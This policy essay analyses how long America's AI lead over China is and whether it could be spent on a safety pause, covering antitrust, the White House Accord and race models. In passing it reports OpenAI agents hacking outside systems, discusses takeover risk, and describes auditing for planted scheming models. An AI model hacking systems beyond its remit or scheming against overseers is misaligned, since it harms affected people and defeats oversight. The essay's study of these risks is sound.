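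Even ten years might not bring the risk very low. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if the international plan in *AI 2040* goes ahead. This is about twice Greenblatt's 7 per cent for Plan A, though Kokotajlo's figure may include catastrophes other than an AI takeover. By their estimates, one or two years could greatly reduce the risk without making it safe to develop superintelligence.

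### When a month is worth most

If a slowdown does not affect followers, a month's delay shortens the leader's lead by a month whenever it happens, so the leader should delay when it does the most good. One reason to wait is that AI systems become better research assistants. Suppose they double the speed of safety research near the start of the explosion and later make it five times as fast. A six-month pause would then produce a year of research at the present pace if taken early, or two and a half years if taken later. In a later pause, researchers would also be studying systems more like the ones they are worried about.

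But a leader that waited too long would be building dangerous systems before it had done the research. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) tries to identify the most dangerous period by asking when the *safety tax* is highest. The safety tax is how much developers have to invest in safety to stay safe, relative to their investment in capability. Cotton-Barratt tentatively concludes that the tax is highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

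Systems about as smart as humans would find it hard to take over, because they would have no independent base of power and would need an enormous amount of computing power to run a secret AI laboratory. They might try to manipulate the company that built them, but the company could be watching for that and would still control the hardware. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to fall again before AI becomes strongly superintelligent, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment. Between these stages, capability research may outpace safety research, which is harder to automate.

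Will Aldred, replying to Cotton-Barratt, questioned whether the tax would fall. The argument that it would fall rests partly on advanced AI being good at philosophical reasoning, which safety research may require. Aldred saw only a 30 or 40 per cent chance that a superintelligence, even one trying to do what its developers wanted, would be competent at philosophy without special effort on their part. Cotton-Barratt answered that safety research needs the narrower skill of reasoning well about questions that have factual answers but that nobody can yet test. Developers could train this skill on practice questions whose answers they already knew. If Aldred's doubts are justified, the dangerous period could last much longer, and a leader would need to save more of its lead for the later stages.

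On Cotton-Barratt's account, the AI 2040 pause would come at about the right time, shortly before the most dangerous period. But under the roadmap, the AI systems have to get through that period after the handover with whatever remains of the lead, so it is especially important to leave them enough of it.

How much a later pause achieves also depends on work done years before. Some security measures require new chip features, which companies cannot add in a few months, and good tests and methods for getting reliable research out of AI also take time to develop. A developer can prepare these things without slowing down. There is an argument for developing AI at nearly full speed until it can accelerate research severalfold, because early systems pose little risk of takeover, competitors are unlikely to slow down if the developer does, and the developer gets useful AI researchers sooner.

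Amodei's account of the OpenAI incident casts doubt on whether early systems are so harmless. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would fall short of an AI takeover, but it could justify an earlier delay. A short early delay also provides practice, which is partly why Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. A company that has never held back a model for two weeks may struggle to do so for six months.

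### What result would end the pause?

Under the international plan in *AI 2040*, the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, but a pause that depends on a lead has to end when the lead runs out, whatever researchers have found. If nobody has agreed beforehand what result would be good enough, officials will face the situation Aschenbrenner imagines, with ambiguous measurements and a rival catching up. They will then have a strong reason to decide that the system is safe.

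Anthropic recently delayed pretraining for a planned six weeks. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. The delay could last longer than planned, but he does not say in the quoted passage what measurement would show that the company had met its new standard.

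A government could instead forbid developers to advance until they had a strong safety case. Lifland and colleagues think this rule would reward a company for choosing a safer algorithm, even one that was ten times less efficient, and would give researchers more time with capable systems by allowing progress when it was safe. But people would have to judge the risk, and a careless or ill-intentioned government could judge it badly. Disputes about individual models also seem unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. For now, the AI Futures Project therefore prefers its cap on capability research, which regulators can enforce without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. They would still need some other basis for deciding when to lift the cap.

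The developers in the earlier example could agree on a standard before they paused. They might require their audit to catch at least 96 of 100 scheming models built by an independent team, without flagging honest ones, and then require the new system to pass it. Agreeing in advance would make it harder to lower the standard later without anyone noticing, though it would still be uncertain whether the planted models resemble a real schemer. They would also have to decide whether to use the system anyway if the lead ran out before it passed, or keep it switched off and let a competitor go first.

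## How long is the American lead, and what shortens it?

In late 2026, most estimates of the American lead over China lie between three months and a year. Nobody who measures general AI capability puts the lead near the two years Aschenbrenner wanted. The estimates differ because people test different skills and count from different dates, and how much America can slow down depends on which estimate is right.

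### How people measure the lead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. For a given open model, it finds the first public closed model that scored as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so by this measure the American lead is about three months. By December 3, the best American model had reached 368 points.

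The figure depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the model's weights. It would have been 52 days on October 23, when Willison tried the model through Moonshot's paid service (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It will grow by one day every day until a better open model comes out.

Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones on its own index by an average of four months since January 2026. Both comparisons use open models as a proxy for China and closed models as a proxy for America. This works as long as the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but it would miss a stronger model that a Chinese company kept closed.

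CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, estimates the lead by finding an American model with the same ability as a Chinese one and comparing their ages. It measures ability with a method borrowed from the scoring of school exams. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimated these numbers from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. In May 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task. In July, CAISI (2026) matched GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to an American model about six months older.

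Amodei gives a looser figure in the November announcement quoted by StanislavKrym, where he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is a usual upper limit, so it is consistent with a lead of three months today. But unlike outsiders such as Raschka, Amodei knows what his own company has not released. In June 2025, before any of these models came out, White House adviser David Sacks estimated that China was three to six months behind.

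### Why the estimates differ

The measured lead depends a good deal on the choice of tests. CAISI puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind, while *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker that uses Artificial Analysis's main index, puts it 3.4 months behind. The spread was wider for DeepSeek V4, because the tests that DeepSeek chose to report implied a gap of only two months. CAISI also found a small gap on contest mathematics, where V4 scored within three points of GPT-5.5. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

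CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones that V4 failed. More probably, public tests make the follower look better than it is, because developers can train towards questions that everyone has seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by 8 to 10 months on private tests and by 4 to 6 months on public ones.

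Old tests also hide differences because every good model scores near the top. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore judges each generation of open models on the tests that mattered at the time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, but converting that into months requires knowing how hard the last few points are to gain.

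Artificial Analysis made its index harder in late October by adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 47 after the change, while the top American score rose from 58 to 65. Some of the widening comes from a newer American model, but 祁 thinks the new tests, which measure whether a model can work by itself for a long time, also exposed a weakness that the old ones had missed.

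People who use the models for long programming jobs see a larger gap between American and Chinese models. 虎嗅网's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, gives more weight to downloads, developers' experience and use in companies than to benchmarks. It rates Chinese models as nearly level with American ones on short tasks and ordinary conversation in Chinese. On long programming jobs, it reports that they lose information and go astray, and it forecasts that they will need another one to two years to catch up. This is one observer's forecast from June. But automated AI research consists largely of long jobs, so the lead that matters for an intelligence explosion may be longer than the general indexes suggest.

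In hacking, the gap has narrowed quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates that recent open models are 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 still scored only 32.2 per cent on a test of building attacks on software, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models. Two months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, its first model with that ability, only five months before, and had restricted it to selected defenders because of the danger.

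All these comparisons use the dates when companies announced or released their models, but they finish models well before then. Suppose an American company tests a model for four months before release and a Chinese company for one. If the Chinese model comes out three months after an equally good American one, the American company finished its model six months before the Chinese company did. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models. Chinese companies may have private models too, which would shorten the lead again.

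Raschka's 93 days also measure how long ago America passed China's present level. A lead, as defined earlier, is how long China would need to reach America's present level. The two periods are equal only if China covers the distance as fast as America did. If American research has recently doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, China would need six months at the old pace to make the progress that took America three. It would need only three months if it sped up in the same way on reaching the same point.

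For general capability, CAISI's estimate of six to eight months seems the best supported, since CAISI compares the countries directly and includes private tests. The nine-month lead in the earlier examples is therefore a little generous. But CAISI's latest overall comparison is from July, and both countries have released stronger models since then.

### Theft

If Chinese agents copied the weights of the best American system, America would lose its lead in time that day, however long it had been. China could run the system without repeating the research and training behind it, provided it had enough chips. America might still have more chips.

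Stolen methods help more slowly, because the thief still has to train a model. Some people doubt they would help much without the practical skill engineers gain from running large training projects. Situational Awareness replies that Chinese companies already have this skill, and that someone could explain the missing recipe in a one-hour call. The quality of Chinese models since 2024 supports the first claim.

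A pause makes theft more damaging. If the leader is still developing AI when someone steals its weights, both sides continue from the same point, and the leader can pull ahead again if it has more chips. If the leader has paused, any progress the thief makes puts the thief ahead. The leader may not know about the theft and may continue the pause, believing it still has a lead. If the chance of theft were 3 per cent each month, the chance of a theft during a six-month pause would be about 17 per cent.

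Good security therefore has to come before a long pause. Putting it in place can take time, and this was one reason for Anthropic's six-week delay. Securing its weights would also protect a company's lead even if it never intended to use that lead to slow down, so people can support this precaution whether or not they want a slowdown.

### Distillation

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), after a joint investigation with the House's China committee, reported that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities, a practice known as distillation. The report drew on a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026), the agencies accused six companies, including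 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot has attributed Kimi K3's improvement to its own architecture, and the columnist 佘 repeats that reply in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026).

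American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation by the autumn of 2026, which allowed a rough test of whether Chinese companies could advance without copying. For about two months, Chinese companies released little that attracted notice, and some observers concluded that they could not. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers a plain counterexample. Neither conclusion is secure. Chinese companies had mostly been releasing fast, cheap versions of their models in those months, which would explain part of the lull. And Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers collected before the defences improved, or on a predecessor that had learned from such answers.

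How much of China's progress comes from America matters a great deal for a pause. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the better question is what would happen to the gap if America slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets through distillation, espionage, smuggled chips, training tasks bought from suppliers, and the use of American models as research tools. They single out distillation because it may have a large effect and looks comparatively easy to reduce.

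Distillation only works on a model the follower can query. If a company keeps its best system for internal research, rivals cannot collect its answers, though they might still steal its weights. During an intelligence explosion, many of the most important systems would probably stay internal for at least a while, so distillation would do less to close the gap and theft would become a larger part of the danger.

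### Open publication and the leader's own delay

American companies also give away part of their lead. Situational Awareness describes Yi-34B, an early Chinese model, as having essentially the architecture of Meta's openly released Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. American open-weight models are now less useful to Chinese companies, because Chinese ones have overtaken them. Raschka puts Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, about six months behind the frontier, twice as far as China's Kimi. A Chinese company would gain little from copying Ergo, but could gain much more from a published method that the leading American companies still use.

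Delays by the leader also shorten its lead, but only if they slow research. A company that holds back a finished model can keep using it internally, so its progress continues, and competitors can't train their own models on the new model's outputs. Public comparisons would still show China catching up, because they exclude unreleased models. Officials who relied on these comparisons might wrongly conclude that America's lead was gone and press the companies to hurry.

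### Chips and export controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wants to slow down and also maintain export controls. Parrack's figures can be used to estimate how much the controls could affect a slowdown. An American laboratory with 3.5 times as many chips as a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If that relationship holds at other ratios, doubling the Chinese laboratory's chips through legal sales or smuggling would reduce the American advantage in research speed to about 1.3 times. If the American laboratory then stopped work, China would close a nine-month lead in about 12 months, compared with 17 at present. Controls that halved the Chinese laboratory's current chips would extend that to about 24 months.

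These figures assume that the Chinese laboratory depends on its own research. Controls would do little against a thief who already had enough chips to run a stolen system. They also take time to work, since they restrict only new supplies of chips. And a shortage can encourage inventiveness. The analysis from 虎嗅网 attributes Chinese developers' attention to efficiency partly to the controls. Such efficiency might help China recover some of the lost ground, though probably not all of it.

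In the longer run, China could make its own chips. Situational Awareness estimated in 2024 that Huawei's best AI chip offered two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. It argued that a determined government could bear this cost, because chip production is only a small part of the cost of a data centre. It was much less certain how many chips China could make. China might have an advantage in electricity, since it had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. A chip shortage may therefore hold China back for a few years, but not through a long slowdown.

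### When a lead is too short to spend

Aschenbrenner wants America to be ready to slow down if it has a two-year lead, but expects it to race if it has only two months. The lead at which the advice changes is somewhere between the two, and depends on how large a reserve America wants and how accurately it can measure its lead.

Suppose America wants to keep three months in reserve and its estimate of the lead may be three months too high. If China moves as fast as America did, these are the longest full stops it can afford:

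| Estimated lead | If the estimate is right | If the lead is really 3 months shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 21 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | none |

With a 24-month lead, the error hardly matters. With a nine-month lead, it halves the time available, because a government that wants to be sure of keeping its reserve can stop for only three months, although it may have six. With a six-month lead, any stop might cut into the reserve, so the cautious advice becomes not to slow down at all. If America wanted six months in reserve, even a nine-month lead would be too short to stop without risking them. CAISI estimates the lead at six to eight months, which is close to the point where the advice changes even with the smaller reserve.

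The true error could be larger. If America planned for a 12-month lead and paused for nine months, but actually led by only three, it would end the pause six months behind. It could try to limit the damage by pausing for a month at a time and measuring the lead again, but Raschka's kind of measurement would be misleading. Until a new Chinese model came out, the apparent lead would grow by a day for every day of the pause, even as Chinese laboratories caught up in private. The next release might then show that most of the lead had gone.

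Underestimating the lead is also harmful. A government that believed it was six months ahead would not stop, and if it was really 12 months ahead, it would have given up nine months of safety work that it had time for. Whether this is worse than overestimating the lead depends on which danger is greater. The advice to hurry when the lead is short assumes that being overtaken by China would be worse than building a dangerous system without enough checks. Someone who considers a misaligned American superintelligence the greater danger could accept a smaller reserve, or none, and would slow down even with a short lead.

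A leader near the threshold can first make its position safer in ways that don't slow its research, such as making distillation harder. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that American companies have already made distillation harder and sped up their own research, and that they therefore worry less about Chinese competitors and feel freer to slow down.

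## Who could decide to spend the American lead?

Several competing companies make America's best AI systems, although the country is treated as a single developer in the arithmetic so far. These companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one slows down alone, another American company will overtake it long before China catches up.

### Nine months ahead of China, one month ahead of each other

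Suppose America is nine months ahead of China. Of its three best companies, B is one month behind A, and C is two months behind A. All three advance at the same pace as the best Chinese company.

A now stops for six months to check its systems. B catches up after one month and C after two. When A starts work again, it is five months behind B and four behind C. B now has America's best systems, which are eight months ahead of China's. A's six-month pause has shortened the national lead by only one month, and America will reach the next dangerous level of capability only one month later than it would have.

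| Who stops for six months | Delay for America as a whole | National lead afterwards | Company in front afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | 8 months | B |
| A and B | 2 months | 7 months | C |
| A, B and C | 6 months | 3 months | A |

If a company is g months behind the leader and pauses for d months, it will reach each milestone g + d months after the leader would have without a pause. America reaches a milestone when its first company does, so the national delay is the smallest g + d among its companies. To delay America by six months, a pause has to include every company less than six months behind the leader, and longer pauses need more participants. If a company five months behind refused to join the six-month pause, the delay would be five months.

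This is a problem for plans that rely on one careful company. Greenblatt's Plan C, for example, assumes the leading company has two to nine months to spend, but A has one month.

Even if only A stopped, it would understand its own systems better and could share what it learned with B and C. Amodei believes that a responsible company can lead its competitors to follow its example, which he calls a race to the top. When people choose Anthropic over other employers because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

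He acknowledges that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. A long pause makes the problem worse. In the example, A loses first place after a month, and some of its influence with it, while it still needs the others to follow. They may adopt a safety practice that requires little sacrifice in order to attract staff, but a six-month delay would require far more.

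### An agreement among the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps towards pacing, by which he means slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

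The first step makes the second more practical, because companies would otherwise have a strong incentive to cheat. If C secretly kept working through a six-month pause, it would go from two months behind A to four months ahead. A and B could not tell this from C's public products, and if they suspected it, they might start cheating too. Evaluators inside all three companies could confirm that work had stopped without passing one company's methods to another.

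Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The main obstacle is probably antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If A, B and C agreed to improve their products more slowly, their customers would get worse products than they would under competition, and a court might well find the agreement illegal.

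A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI companies to slow down from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that a group cannot defend such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The companies could share research on how models fail with less legal risk. They could also lobby Congress for a law that slowed them all, since antitrust law generally lets competitors petition the government together.

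Congress could exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law, but critics distrust the companies that want this. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and suggests a way to structure safety talks until there is real leadership in Washington. Their suspicion has a precedent. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled the case. Competitors who are allowed to slow down a dangerous technology together may also find it convenient to delay an expensive safety measure. An exemption would reduce this danger if it covered only delays to capability research and required government officials to attend the talks.

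Agreements of this kind also tend to favor whoever is ahead, because if every company stops for six months, the leader is still first at the end. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it down. Amodei presents the protection of commercial advantage as a merit of coordinated pacing, since a company will agree more readily to a slowdown that preserves its position. Karpf reports that two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, nevertheless responded favorably.

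Amodei adds that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead over China. But unless China also slows down, each month of a common pause shortens that lead by a month. His claim depends on export controls, less copying by Chinese companies, or the third step.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

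A limit on capability, unlike a common pause, lets the other companies catch up with the leader. If A reaches the limit today and cannot yet show adequate safeguards, it has to wait. B reaches the limit a month later and C a month after that, and A's lead is gone. The first company to prove that it has good safeguards may then go ahead. This gives the companies a reason to compete on safety, but also a reason to press for an easy standard of proof. The leader might prefer a common pause, which protects its position, while its followers might prefer the limit.

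The national lead would shrink too. If the limit did not apply to Chinese companies, one of them would reach it nine months after A and could continue past it. The American companies would have to prove that their safeguards work within those nine months, drop the limit, or let China overtake them.

The parties also need a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. At one fifth, its perplexity falls to 5, so a lower figure means better prediction. The measure is simple, and an inspector could calculate it without deciding which jobs or exams matter most.

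Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it much better at long projects without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its systems became more dangerous. An agreement would probably need several measures, including tests of how well a system can do AI research.

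### A rule for everyone

A law could solve the single-holdout problem without requiring the companies to trust one another. If it applied to every developer within reach of the frontier, none could take first place by refusing to join. It would also avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because the government would impose the delay.

In November, Amodei set out five principles for such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI building its own successors, as it would in an intelligence explosion. The first three principles would mainly show the government and the public what the companies were doing. Most of the delay would come from the speed limits and the pacing, so a law with only the first three might make AI safer while using up very little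 of the lead.

Karpf's main objection to Amodei's September plan is that it relied too much on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator from METR can report that a company has broken its promise, but cannot fine the company or stop its training run. Amodei's turn to legislation two months later partly answers this objection. But Congress must be willing to pass laws, and for now the federal government has chosen a voluntary document.

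President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, after meeting the heads of the leading companies. He signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Despite its name, the accord is not specifically about superintelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

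According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the one-page text, each company promises four layers of controls:

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. It will also make sure that they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
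2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations over time.

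None of the four layers requires a company to slow down. An auditor could find every control working as intended at a company that was advancing as fast as it could. The Accord also does not cover every American developer. Amazon, whose best open model is about six months behind the frontier, did not sign. If the signatories used their regular meetings to arrange a long pause, they would have to bring in Amazon and others like it. The president's signature would probably not protect them from an antitrust suit. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by government officials does not make an illegal agreement lawful.

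The Accord has no legal force either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, a board committee would receive such warnings, which might help, but the company would still decide whether to act on them.

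The people involved disagree about how much the Accord settles. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei's reaction with that of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who treated the work as finished and credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the Accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The outside audit is probably the most useful part for a country that wants to be able to spend its lead, because evaluators would already be at work in the companies if the government later decided to limit the pace of research.

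### One national project

The national project that Aschenbrenner proposed would go much further by merging A, B and C into one developer. In 2024, he predicted that it would exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. An order to stop for six months would then delay America by six months, and nobody would need to negotiate with American competitors or catch them cheating.

Pooling the companies' chips would also give the project more room to slow down. If Parrack's figures for single laboratories also hold for whole countries, America's ninefold advantage in computing power would make its project about three times as fast as a Chinese project with all of China's chips. The American project could then run at a third of full speed without losing any of its lead. This estimate is optimistic, because some of the chips would still have to serve customers, and rival companies with different software and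 methods would take time to combine. A merger in the middle of an intelligence explosion could use up months of the lead before any safety work began.

The most serious objection to a national project is the power it would give its leaders. They could use the same chain of command to order a pause or to abuse their power. Today, a president who wants to abuse the office needs help from many soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse or tell the press. AI systems that obeyed the project's leaders could do much of that work without objecting. If the project also had the only superintelligence in the country, no court, newspaper or company would have a comparable system to detect or resist the abuse.

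Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give somebody this power in any case, and he would rather it go to a government with a constitution, courts and elections than to a company's chief executive. His preference is reasonable if the alternative is a single company far ahead of the rest. But the American companies are only a few months apart, so each limits what the others can do, and the government can regulate them all. A national project would remove that check, while an enforceable rule could slow the companies down and keep them separate. If a project became necessary for other reasons, Congress could at least require its approval for the most important decisions and records of the instructions officials gave to the systems.

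A single project would also be more vulnerable to its own mistakes. Three companies with different training methods may produce models with different faults, and one company's models can help test another's. Kokotajlo's group hopes to use independently trained systems in this way. A single project could deliberately train several kinds of model, but its leaders would be tempted to use most of their chips on the best one. If they misjudged the danger, no separate developer would have the knowledge and authority to contradict them.

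Security, however, is a reason to prefer a single project. The government could guard one project more closely than several companies, and theft is especially harmful during a pause. It could get part of this benefit without merging the companies by requiring every frontier company to meet the same security standard.

### What American leaders have said about slowing down

A national project would slow down only if the president wanted it to, and a law would need the support of Congress. In late 2026 neither seems likely. Trump opposes federal AI legislation. Basu reports that on the day of the Accord Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and that he increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice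 president also spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Trump also gave reporters a practical reason. He said it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He expects people to use them for good, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with those who don't. This policy protects against criminals more than against a model that causes harm without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did. The complexity of the models could also be a reason to give inspectors more time with them.

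House Speaker Mike Johnson gave another explanation for the lack of legislation. According to Duball, he said that consensus in Congress was elusive and that technical progress had made the ideas in an earlier report by a House AI task force obsolete. If AI progress can make a law obsolete before Congress agrees on it, this problem will get worse as progress speeds up. State legislatures have filled some of the gap, though Duball describes their efforts as focused on narrower matters such as chatbots and automated decisions.

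Johnson, Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have all cited the race with China when they rejected or qualified calls for a slowdown. Even Amodei, after the White House meeting, spoke of the need to win the race and "win safely". Their concern has some merit. With a lead of six to eight months, America could end up level with China or barely ahead if it stopped for half a year and China did not slow down.

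The objection about China is much weaker when the delay is small. A 14-day wait for each new model would use up only about four weeks of the lead, by the AI Futures Project's estimates. An official who rejects even that because of China must either want to keep nearly the whole lead in reserve or believe that the wait would use up much more of it. Outside audits and better security would use up less of the lead than the wait would. The Accord shows that the administration will accept some such precautions, as long as companies adopt them voluntarily.

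Critics think the officials have misunderstood where the danger comes from. Alex Pascal, who directs a research center on the internet and society at Harvard, told NPR that the race drives AI companies to make unsafe decisions, while the American public bears the consequences. Pascal wants legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in how the race works. Karpf likewise blames the present dangers on a few unrestrained companies competing for customers and investors. Much of that competition is between American companies, and a longer lead over China would not reduce it.

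Aschenbrenner hopes that America would use a longer lead for safety, but that depends partly on why Trump, Johnson and Bessent object to slowing down. If they object only because the lead is now less than a year, they might agree to slow down if it were two years. But if they see any lead as an advantage to protect, a longer one will not change their minds.

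## Do models and experiments predict that leaders are more careful?

Researchers have built mathematical models of AI races to study when a leader would choose to slow down. In the best-known model, a leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, but in a newer one, a longer lead can make it less willing to stop. The models differ mainly in what the leader gains by staying far ahead.

### A model in which a lead buys safety

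*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

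A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's choice depends on its gap Δ over the second team. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so its chance of success would be just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

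s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can win at any safety level up to Δ/e, and a disaster would hurt it too, so it chooses Δ/e, capped at 1 (complete safety). Doubling the gap Δ therefore doubles the leader's safety until it reaches the cap.

With a gap of 0.2 and the greatest enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.3, the second team could win by setting its own safety just under 0.1. Its chance of success would be poor, but coming second would give it nothing. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could raise its safety to 0.4.

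The gap can be converted into months. A gap of 1 equals what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions, so if full precautions take M months, a lead of L months is a gap of L/M, and the leader's safety is L/(eM). The table shows the chance of disaster.

| Lead | Precautions take 12 months, e = 1 | 12 months, e = 0.5 | 36 months, e = 1 | 36 months, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 83% | 67% | 94% | 89% |
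| 9 months | 25% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 24 months | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

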